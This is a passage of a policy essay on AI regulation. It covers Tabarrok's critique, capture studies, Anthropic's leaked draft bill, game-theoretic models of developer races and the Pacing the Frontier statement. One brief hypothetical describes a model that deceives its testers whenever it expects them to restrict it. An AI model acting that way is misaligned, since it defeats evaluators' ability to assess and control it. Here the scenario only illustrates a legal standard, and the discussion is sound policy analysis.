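The fourth step applies even to successful campaigns. At the same 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok takes this as a sign that, in politics, everyone uses fear of AI to support something they already wanted. The essay's main precedent is US environmental review law, which environmentalists fought for and which now obstructs some clean energy projects.

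In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, tlevin replied that the argument about incentives shows only that governments regulate AI badly by default, not that a particular rule is bad or that campaigning for it does harm. Tabarrok answered that environmentalists had also asked for specific powers, and that arguments for one AI rule also support many others, including nonsensical ones. But, as tlevin then said, a few bad examples aren't enough. Tabarrok would have to show that failures are more common than successes such as the ban on leaded petrol, or more similar to the case of AI.

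Another reader, Mjreard, thought Tabarrok was comparing the wrong alternatives. Politicians will pass some laws about AI anyway, because newspapers, unions and technology companies are asking for them. If safety advocates stay away, the same laws will pass without their best ideas. In the early 2000s, supporters of solar research in Germany got public money for it and greatly helped the climate, without having to defend the rest of German energy policy, some of which was bad. If small, organised groups win in politics, people worried about AI should presumably form such a group.

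Tabarrok conceded that this was fair but repeated the warning about side effects. After this exchange, the fourth step seems to be advice on how to campaign. An advocate takes a real risk by frightening legislators without giving them a specific proposal, and a smaller one by asking for one narrow rule.

### Four ways a safety law could backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes in more detail how good intentions might go wrong. It consists of four short pieces of fiction, the first two involving an invented regulator, the AI and ML Safety Administration. The author doesn't expect all four to happen, and wrote some to be mutually exclusive, but strongly expects more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

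In the first story, Alice works on a company's alignment and safety team. She is worried about a new model's abilities, which nobody has fully explored. But the regulator won't approve the model until it gets better at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Although everyone knows the rules are out of date, Alice's manager tells her to work only on recognising these faces or lose her job. This takes up time in which she might have found a real danger. The author compares this to the ethics boards that approve research on human subjects.

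The story is only partly about regulation. Alice has already spent two months on her own investigation without finding anything, and the manager's boss is increasingly irritated. An unregulated company might well have moved her to a product launch instead.

In the second story, a government agency favours organisations that fit its application process. It refuses, without explanation, a small group's request for computing time to run a harmless interpretability experiment, but approves enormous requests from leading AI companies and arms manufacturers, which have dealt with the government for years. One character explains that the coalition behind the agency wanted incompatible things, so the agency ended up with procedures and no coherent goal. Such favouritism is plausible wherever officials ration computing power. It is less of a worry under a law that applies only above a very high threshold,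 because a small experiment wouldn't need permission.

In the third, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone frightens the US into shutting down its AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, and work continues in China. Within four years AI is as advanced as it was before the shutdown, but it is being developed in more countries, some of them less concerned about safety. The alignment research that Americans did on weak systems in the meantime is nearly useless. The author thinks this exact sequence is unlikely. The story is mainly a warning about one country acting alone, and would probably make some readers more supportive of an international agreement.

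In the last story, which concerns entrenchment, Congress requires a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. This puts an end to useful open models, which anyone could download and modify, so everybody has to buy AI from a few large companies. Their profits double. Eventually three corporations make more than half of everything manufactured in the US and more or less dictate policy to the government. Howard (2023) likewise argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would probably concentrate power in unsustainable ways.

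How safety rules affect competition depends largely on who has to comply. Anthropic (2026) proposes rules that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be exempt, so the largest companies would bear costs that their smaller rivals wouldn't. The rules could still discourage a large company from giving its models away.

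*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another post from around the same time, predicts that companies will also evade a licensing law by presenting a new and more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one, to avoid paying for a new certificate. It compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX 8.

Governments probably have most of these faults when they regulate aviation too, but their rules still make flying safer. Engineers largely agree on what makes an aircraft safe, though. There is less agreement about AI, so the rules may only reflect the views of whoever was winning the political argument when they were written.

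### Is an unregulated race worse?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was frustrated by Tabarrok's essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. In the LessWrong comments, he said that supporters of regulation already know governments often make things worse, but want to try anyway because they think leaving AGI (AI with the full range of human abilities) unregulated is even more dangerous. He asked what Tabarrok thought would happen without regulation.

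The AI researcher Richard Ngo distrusts arguments of this kind. He argued that if you think disaster is nearly certain, your best hope is that you are mistaken, so you should avoid drastic actions that would cause harm if you were. For example, the powers needed to control AI worldwide could lead to totalitarianism, and governments might be worse at alignment than companies would have been.

Kokotajlo replied that surgery also often goes badly, but we operate on patients who would probably die without it. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how likely catastrophe is without regulation. Let *p* be that likelihood, *r* the share of it that regulation would remove, and *h* the chance that regulation would cause a new catastrophe. Regulation is worthwhile, roughly, if *p* × *r* is greater than *h*.

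Suppose *r* is a quarter and *h* is 5%. Someone who puts *p* at 80% expects regulation to remove 20 percentage points of risk and should support it, while someone who puts *p* at 10% expects it to remove only 2.5 points, less than *h*, and should oppose it. They disagree about regulation even though they agree about how competent governments are. Ngo similarly argued that people with estimates of 10% and 80% used to be natural political allies, but may not be once the second group starts asking for very strong controls.

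The size of *h* varies with the policy. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems will behave as intended. It is hard to see how this would produce a dictatorship. Ngo's worries apply much more naturally to the maximal proposal, a single United Nations project in which many countries would vote on each major training run and no one else could do AGI research.

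Some people support strong controls because they fear totalitarianism. Wei Dai, who arguably grew up under totalitarianism, thinks AGI makes it more likely and favours a pause partly to allow time to prevent it. But Rudi C expected governments to restrain most developers while centralised powers carried on, and thought this would "almost surely" end in a dystopia.

Delay does harm even if nothing goes wrong politically. Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent those deaths, a one-year pause has to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Kokotajlo thought a pause at the right moment would lower it by more than ten points. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much above 10%, found a 0.7-point reduction plausible but was sceptical of the explanations people had given of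 how a pause would help. His calculation favours AI because it assumes that a new system would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived.

Kokotajlo is also worried about regulatory capture, and once considered it the most likely outcome of AI regulation. In 2024 politicians were mostly discussing tests and safeguards, and Kokotajlo feared that these would end up pausing everyone except the big companies that most needed to be paused. Kokotajlo preferred a general pause because it is simpler and therefore harder to corrupt.

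### Evidence of capture

There are clear cases of capture outside AI. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers. Investigators found that its staff had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports.

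Most of the evidence on regulatory capture in AI is expert opinion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with specialists in government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The paper defines capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a bad law that nobody in the industry wanted isn't capture, and neither is a good law that the industry successfully lobbied for.

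The interviewees most often mentioned the six channels of influence below, as the published abstract of *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or direct research that officials rely on | 10 |
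| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees thought that industry capture would produce weak rules or none. Stigler's theory predicts that regulation will entrench incumbents, but only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that this was happening. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

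Most interviewees also didn't believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Capture is hard to identify, because the interviewees suggested 14 different goals for regulation. Wei and colleagues also showed people a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the list may have prompted some of the answers in the table. In early 2024 no government in the US, UK or EU was enforcing general-purpose AI rules, so the industry had no inspectors to win over.

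A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), listed 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest requires light regulation. The 249 instances are limited evidence of how common capture is, because Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure its extent. They also use a wider definition than Wei and colleagues, counting some lawbreaking by companies, such as violations of privacy law.

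Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, takes a more philosophical approach and comes closer to Stigler. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety offers enormous potential for this. The paper describes the injustices that could result and finds problems with several proposed remedies. Because the argument is about what could happen, it gives legislators a reason to check who would profit from a safety rule, but little idea of how likely capture is.

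Companies can also use safety work to resist oversight. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that developers present alignment techniques and evaluation frameworks as answers to public concerns, and that these also serve to influence the law. Companies can also complain of regulatory capture to defeat a regulation they dislike, as the LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* describes. An investor in AI start-ups who calls a safety bill a plot by the largest developers may be right, but also has money at stake.

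### Anthropic's framework and the leaked bill

Anthropic's 2026 proposals show how a company's public position can change before it reaches Congress. In June, Anthropic published a framework for regulating the most capable models. It would require developers to test for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish the results and let an independent evaluator examine them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said governments should have the power to block dangerous models.

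On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing legislators a confidential draft bill. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. The details in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and in Hashim's article suggest that this was only partly true.

| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
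| Evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing; shared funding could keep evaluators independent | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them if payment doesn't depend on the results |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including action by an agency when an evaluator finds a significant risk | Commerce must persuade a federal court that there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
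| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only narrowly | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews at least once a year which developers the rules cover | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe |

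Some of the draft comes from the framework. In June, Anthropic had suggested several safeguards against abuse, including that an agency might have to go to court before it could act. But by the company's test, a federal law as weak as the draft shouldn't override state law.

Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. The court would also give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress had introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators and license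 them.

The word "imminent" would be a particular problem for alignment. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model deceives its testers whenever it expects them to restrict it. That would be alarming, but the evaluator might not know when, or even whether, the deception would cause $1 billion of damage, so a court could easily decide that the risk wasn't imminent.

Hashim thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules and in how it dealt with containment failures and automated AI research. There was also a reason to limit officials' discretion, since the US government had made Anthropic suspend two models earlier in the year with little explanation. Hashim sees the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch, and Tabarrok would presumably sympathise. The June framework had suggested a compromise for emergencies, in which an agency could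 act at once but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

Three days after the leak, Hashim reported that Anthropic's head of federal affairs had called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported that the company would revise the draft. The draft fits the main prediction of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, that industry influence would lead to weak rules, although it wasn't capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because the bill hadn't been passed. The episode also suggests that Olson's large, silent public can have effective representatives, since a few advocacy groups obtained the promise of a revision within days, though only because somebody leaked the text.

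According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Dario Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the language. He admitted to mistakes in the process, had not read the document himself, and said the team had gone beyond its intended task. If that account is right, part of the problem is that some congressional offices asked a company they might regulate for help with the wording. Stricter lobbying rules alone could leave those offices with less information and no better draft. Wei and colleagues recommend giving governments more technical expertise and funding AI research independent of the industry, so that legislators can get advice from other sources.

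## The argument that only government can stop a race between developers

Some people want government to intervene even if it is as slow, ill-informed and self-interested as its critics believe, because they worry about race dynamics, in which each developer cuts back on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. If every company would like to slow down but none can do so alone without falling behind, even a mediocre regulator could leave them all better off.

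### Why well-meaning companies may race

Companies can end up in a race even if none of them is reckless. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, believe that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to take. (All three worked at OpenAI at the time.) Testing takes time and money, so a company that does less of it can expect to finish sooner. Its rivals then fall behind and cut their own testing to catch up. Once they have all done this, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if everyone had stayed careful, but their systems are more dangerous.

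Good intentions don't necessarily stop a race. Askell and colleagues note that the developer that wins might release a system it considers worse than no system at all, if it expected to be even worse off when a rival released one first.

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for safety failures. With AI, customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, and much of the harm may fall on other people.

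The argument assumes that being first is valuable. In some industries, companies that enter later do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If AI is like that, companies have less reason to race.

### How good a regulator has to be

In this illustrative game, two companies are developing similar AI systems, and each decides whether to be careful or cut corners. The table gives invented payoffs for one company.

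| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

The company gains 1 by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both cut corners and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if neither did. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a regulator starts fining companies that cut corners. A fine costs a company *f*. The regulator catches a corner-cutter with probability *p*, but it also makes mistakes, and fines a careful company with probability *q*. On average, cutting corners now costs *p* × *f* and being careful costs *q* × *f*. Care pays only if the difference is larger than the 1 that a company gains by cutting corners:

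(*p* − *q*) × *f* > 1

| Regulator | *f* | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*) × *f* | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate and prompt | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | Being careful |
| Prompt, but often fines careful companies | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Cutting corners |
| Fairly accurate, but slow | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Cutting corners |

The slow regulator imposes the same fine of 5, but a company that has already won the market by the time it pays might count the fine as only 2.

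A bigger fine can make up for delay. If delay removes 60% of a fine's effect, a fine of 7 works like one of 2.8, and 0.4 × 2.8 is 1.12, so being careful is again the better choice. Bigger fines help much less when the regulator has poor judgement. With *q* at 0.4, the fine has to be more than 10. At 11, a careful company would expect to lose 4.4 to mistaken fines and end with −1.4, which is worse than the 1 it earned in the unregulated race.

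So in this game, officials' ability to tell careful companies from careless ones matters more than their speed. Outside the game, bigger fines can't fully make up for delay because, as with lawsuits, a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical model of an AI race. It works like this:

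1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins and builds the first powerful AI.
4. With probability *s*, the winner's AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

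Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They first consider the case where no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already wins 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the extra risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

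The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, they give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
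| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

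A more recent model also suggests that rivals make things worse. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

Surprisingly, teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, which is a problem for the case that developers should reveal more. But the teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much risk to take.

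The model also has no regulator. It gives a reason to fear a race, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, which companies could in principle do without a government.

### Could companies hold back on their own?

Askell and colleagues describe five things that make cooperation more likely. One is a company's trust that its rivals will also be careful. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above: a higher reward when everyone is careful (the 3), a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone (the 0), a smaller gain for one that cuts corners alone (the 4), and a worse result when everyone cuts corners (the 1).

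In the original game trust doesn't help, because a company earns more by cutting corners even if its rival is certain to be careful. But suppose customers punish a company that cuts corners alone, so that it earns 2 instead of 4. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *t* now expects to earn 3*t* by being careful and 1 + *t* by cutting corners, so it does better by being careful if *t* is above a half. A government might therefore not need to police everything, if it could change the payoffs enough that companies which trust their rivals to be careful would choose to be careful too.

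Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without government. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is a stable outcome. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, restraint remains stable but racing does not.

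This challenges the claim that only government can stop a race, because frightened companies might stop by themselves. But they might do so only if the risk were very high. Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms grow by 10% a year if both race and 5% a year if both keep level with safety. By the model's formula, with a constant risk, the two firms together do better by holding back only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. They would accept a 4% annual risk, which most people would consider outrageous for a global catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

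Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, so public money for alignment research might calm a race as well as make the systems safer. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in their model, because a firm can build up a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic for today's companies, which watch each other closely and can change course.

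Real people also react to their rivals. In a two-company game by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a similar race responded to their opponent's previous choices, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their behaviour. The experiment is only suggestive, because a company has boards, lawyers and engineers who might restrain it, but it is a reason to doubt that hiring cautious people would be enough.

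### When regulating a race does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that regulation helps in only some races. In its model, companies can be safe or unsafe. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast as a safe one, but one that is always unsafe has a probability *r* of losing everything.

Take a race with a large prize that somebody will win soon. If all the companies are unsafe, each expects (1 − *r*) × *s* times what it would get if all were safe. They are therefore better off being safe if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But companies copy whichever rivals are doing well, and a lone unsafe company does very well until its luck runs out. Safe behaviour spreads only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

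- If *r* is below 33%, companies race, and they benefit from it. Regulation would only delay something useful.
- Between 33% and 78%, companies race although they would all do better if they didn't. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and it is where regulation helps.
- Above 78%, the danger is enough to make companies careful without a regulator.

The dilemma zone grows as more companies join the race. If the prize is a long way off, companies in the model may be more careful than is good for them, in which case a government should encourage risk-taking rather than discourage it.

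These thresholds shouldn't be applied to catastrophic risks, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the companies in the race. At *r* = 30%, racing looks good because 0.7 × 1.5 is 1.05, slightly more than 1. People outside the industry wouldn't accept a 30% chance of disaster to make the companies 5% better off. Han and colleagues also checked what happens when racers share the damage, and the zones for a short race stayed the same, but their welfare measure still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Their warning about overregulation makes more sense for an AI product whose failure would mainly hurt its maker.

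A follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), proposes a compromise. Companies could choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that signed and then broke it would face penalties. In the model, this gave good results in every kind of short race, though somebody would still have to enforce the agreement.

Most of these models assume that the winner gets nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, points out that companies might have less reason to race if they tested each other's systems or shared extraordinary profits widely. But companies would have to agree to do this, which is hard for the same reasons that slowing down is.

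### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The appeal that AI company employees made to the US government in July 2026 was a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on the 28th. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the full text, which had 1,224 signatures a day later. To pace the frontier is to limit deliberately how fast companies develop the most capable AI. (This has nothing to do with the pacing problem in regulation.)

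The signatories said that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They wanted an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause.

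Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was absent.

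The comments that some signatories left, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied along with the list of names, explain why they turned to government:

- Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought that competition was making all the labs minimise their work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders thought there was an uncomfortably high chance of things going terribly wrong.
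- Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."
- Jeff Klingner, also at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people in the US, China and the various labs could all see that the others wanted to slow down too.
- Jasmine Wang of OpenAI expected AI research to go much faster than was ideal for safety unless somebody changed the companies' default incentives, and thought international coordination had to go through governments.

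Some signatories distrust government too. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who firmly opposes regulatory capture and is wary of how any government might use such powerful technology, described the endorsement as conflicted. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Drago signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis was likely to be bad.

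The statement had critics on both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, called it progress but said it still played down the danger. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also listed complaints about regulatory capture, naivety about China, and AI companies asking Washington to stop work that they could theoretically stop themselves.

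The last complaint isn't very convincing. The industry as a whole could stop, but no single employee or company can make it stop, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The worry about capture is harder to dismiss, since the statement names no particular rule and a bad one could easily protect the companies whose staff signed. The statement is good evidence that many insiders feel pressure to go faster than they would like. But the signers are a small, self-selected minority of the workforce, and they have no special knowledge of whether governments could do better.

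### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

In September 2026, state legislators asked developers to negotiate their own slowdown and to let third parties verify it. Verification is hard because the most dangerous work may happen entirely inside a company. An inspector can count the models a company releases, but it's much harder to know what the company is training or how much of its research is done by AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in a comment on the statement that if governance covered only public models, the most advanced capabilities might move into private systems that few people could examine.

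Secrecy also gives companies a reason to cheat. At the four-month doubling rate, a company that secretly broke an agreement for six months could nearly triple the length of the tasks its AI can handle before anyone noticed. By then its rivals might be unable to catch up.

If developers notice in time that a rival has broken the agreement, they can publish the evidence and hope that customers care, or they can go back to racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of renewed racing can sometimes deter cheating, but carrying it out brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. The agreement also doesn't bind companies that never joined or were founded afterwards.

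Companies usually deal with such problems by signing a contract and suing anyone who breaks it, but here competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the biggest AI companies to release better models more slowly looks rather like a cartel's promise to produce less. Good motives might not make it legal. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, supposedly because cheap work would be unsafe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the ban and rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

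Several signatories raised this problem. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected a slowdown to come with "a host of eg antitrust issues", and Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination.

Antitrust law probably allows some cooperation. Companies that share safety research or adopt the same tests can still compete on everything else, and Askell and colleagues stress that cooperating on safety doesn't mean giving up competition. An agreement to limit the speed of development is much riskier legally. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers or competitors can still sue. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption.

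An agreement among companies would probably need some help from government, even if officials designed none of it. That is a much smaller role than writing technical standards, and a government with little expertise could manage it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but also wanted labs to start designing mechanisms before the US government got involved.

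### Foreign rivals and the state's own race

The main objection to this argument is that a national government can stop only the race inside its own borders. US rules would probably exempt the US military, and they would leave Chinese developers free to overtake American ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear this outcome, especially because China's freely downloadable models are closing the gap. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that coordinating American labs might be straightforward and that an arms race with China was a much greater threat. Companies can also move abroad, and Askell and colleagues warned that national regulation might lead countries to compete for them by offering weaker rules.

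One reply is that slowing the leaders also slows those who copy them. A developer that is behind can save a lot of work by learning from the leader's published research, imitating its models' answers or hiring its staff. If the leader stops producing anything new, there is less to copy. This seems right, but the effect is temporary. Suppose a copier is six months behind and the leader pauses for a year. The copier catches up after perhaps eight or nine months, because it has to do more of the work itself. From then on the pause no longer slows it, and the leader has gained some time for safety but lost its lead.

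One of Tabarrok's readers made the same point about military AI, which draws on commercial research. The point no longer applies if the military does that research itself.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that a country gains little by abandoning safety rules, even if it cares only about its own security. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it depends on three false promises.

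The first argument for loosening safety rules is that it would secure a lasting lead. But AI capabilities spread quickly, and the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It makes little sense to give up safety permanently for a lead that disappears within months. The second argument is that looser rules would speed up innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness.

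The third promise is greater security. Abiri argues that weak rules make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term. Later, they could give many more people the ability to make biological weapons. In the long term, countries would be racing to deploy AI that none of them could control.

Abiri is most convincing on the third promise, because a country doesn't become safer by being first to lose control of its own AI. The evidence on innovation is weaker because it comes largely from pollution rules, and a rule that stopped companies from training more capable models would slow them down. The claim about leads also has a gap, because two systems can get similar scores on a test and still differ a lot in real work. And if AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months could become a very large one before anyone copied the leading system.

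*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also focuses on how much a country gains by winning. It models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but makes its AI less safe. The paper argues that self-interest could lead both countries to choose the moratorium.

In a simplified version of the game, two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning, and a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 60%. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1.

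| | Coming second is worth 0.5 | Coming second is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause while the rival pauses | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Race while the rival races | 0.64 | 0.43 |

If second place is worth half as much as first, each country does better by pausing, whatever the other does, but if second place is worth nothing, each does better by racing. If Abiri is right that leads don't last, second place is worth quite a lot, and the two governments may be more afraid of losing than they should be.

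That makes an international agreement look possible, and it is the only one of these replies that would deal directly with foreign companies and armies. Some experts Nolan consulted suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can check on the other. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the US and China would be enough to begin with. But verification would be even harder than between American companies, because no court or regulator has authority over both countries.

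There was little sign of such an agreement in the autumn of 2026. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that the US president had turned down the idea, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Trump had just announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

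## Proposals that plan for an unreliable government

Some supporters of regulation accept most of the criticisms of government and try to design rules that would do some good anyway. One approach gives officials a job so simple that even a mediocre government could manage it. Another leaves the hard technical judgements to private firms, insurers and courts.

### Four ways to slow AI development

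In August 2026, a week after the Pacing the Frontier statement, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project suggested four ways the US government might act on it in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group worked out the options in less than a week and calls them tentative. All four would work best with auditors who have roughly the same access to a company as its own employees.

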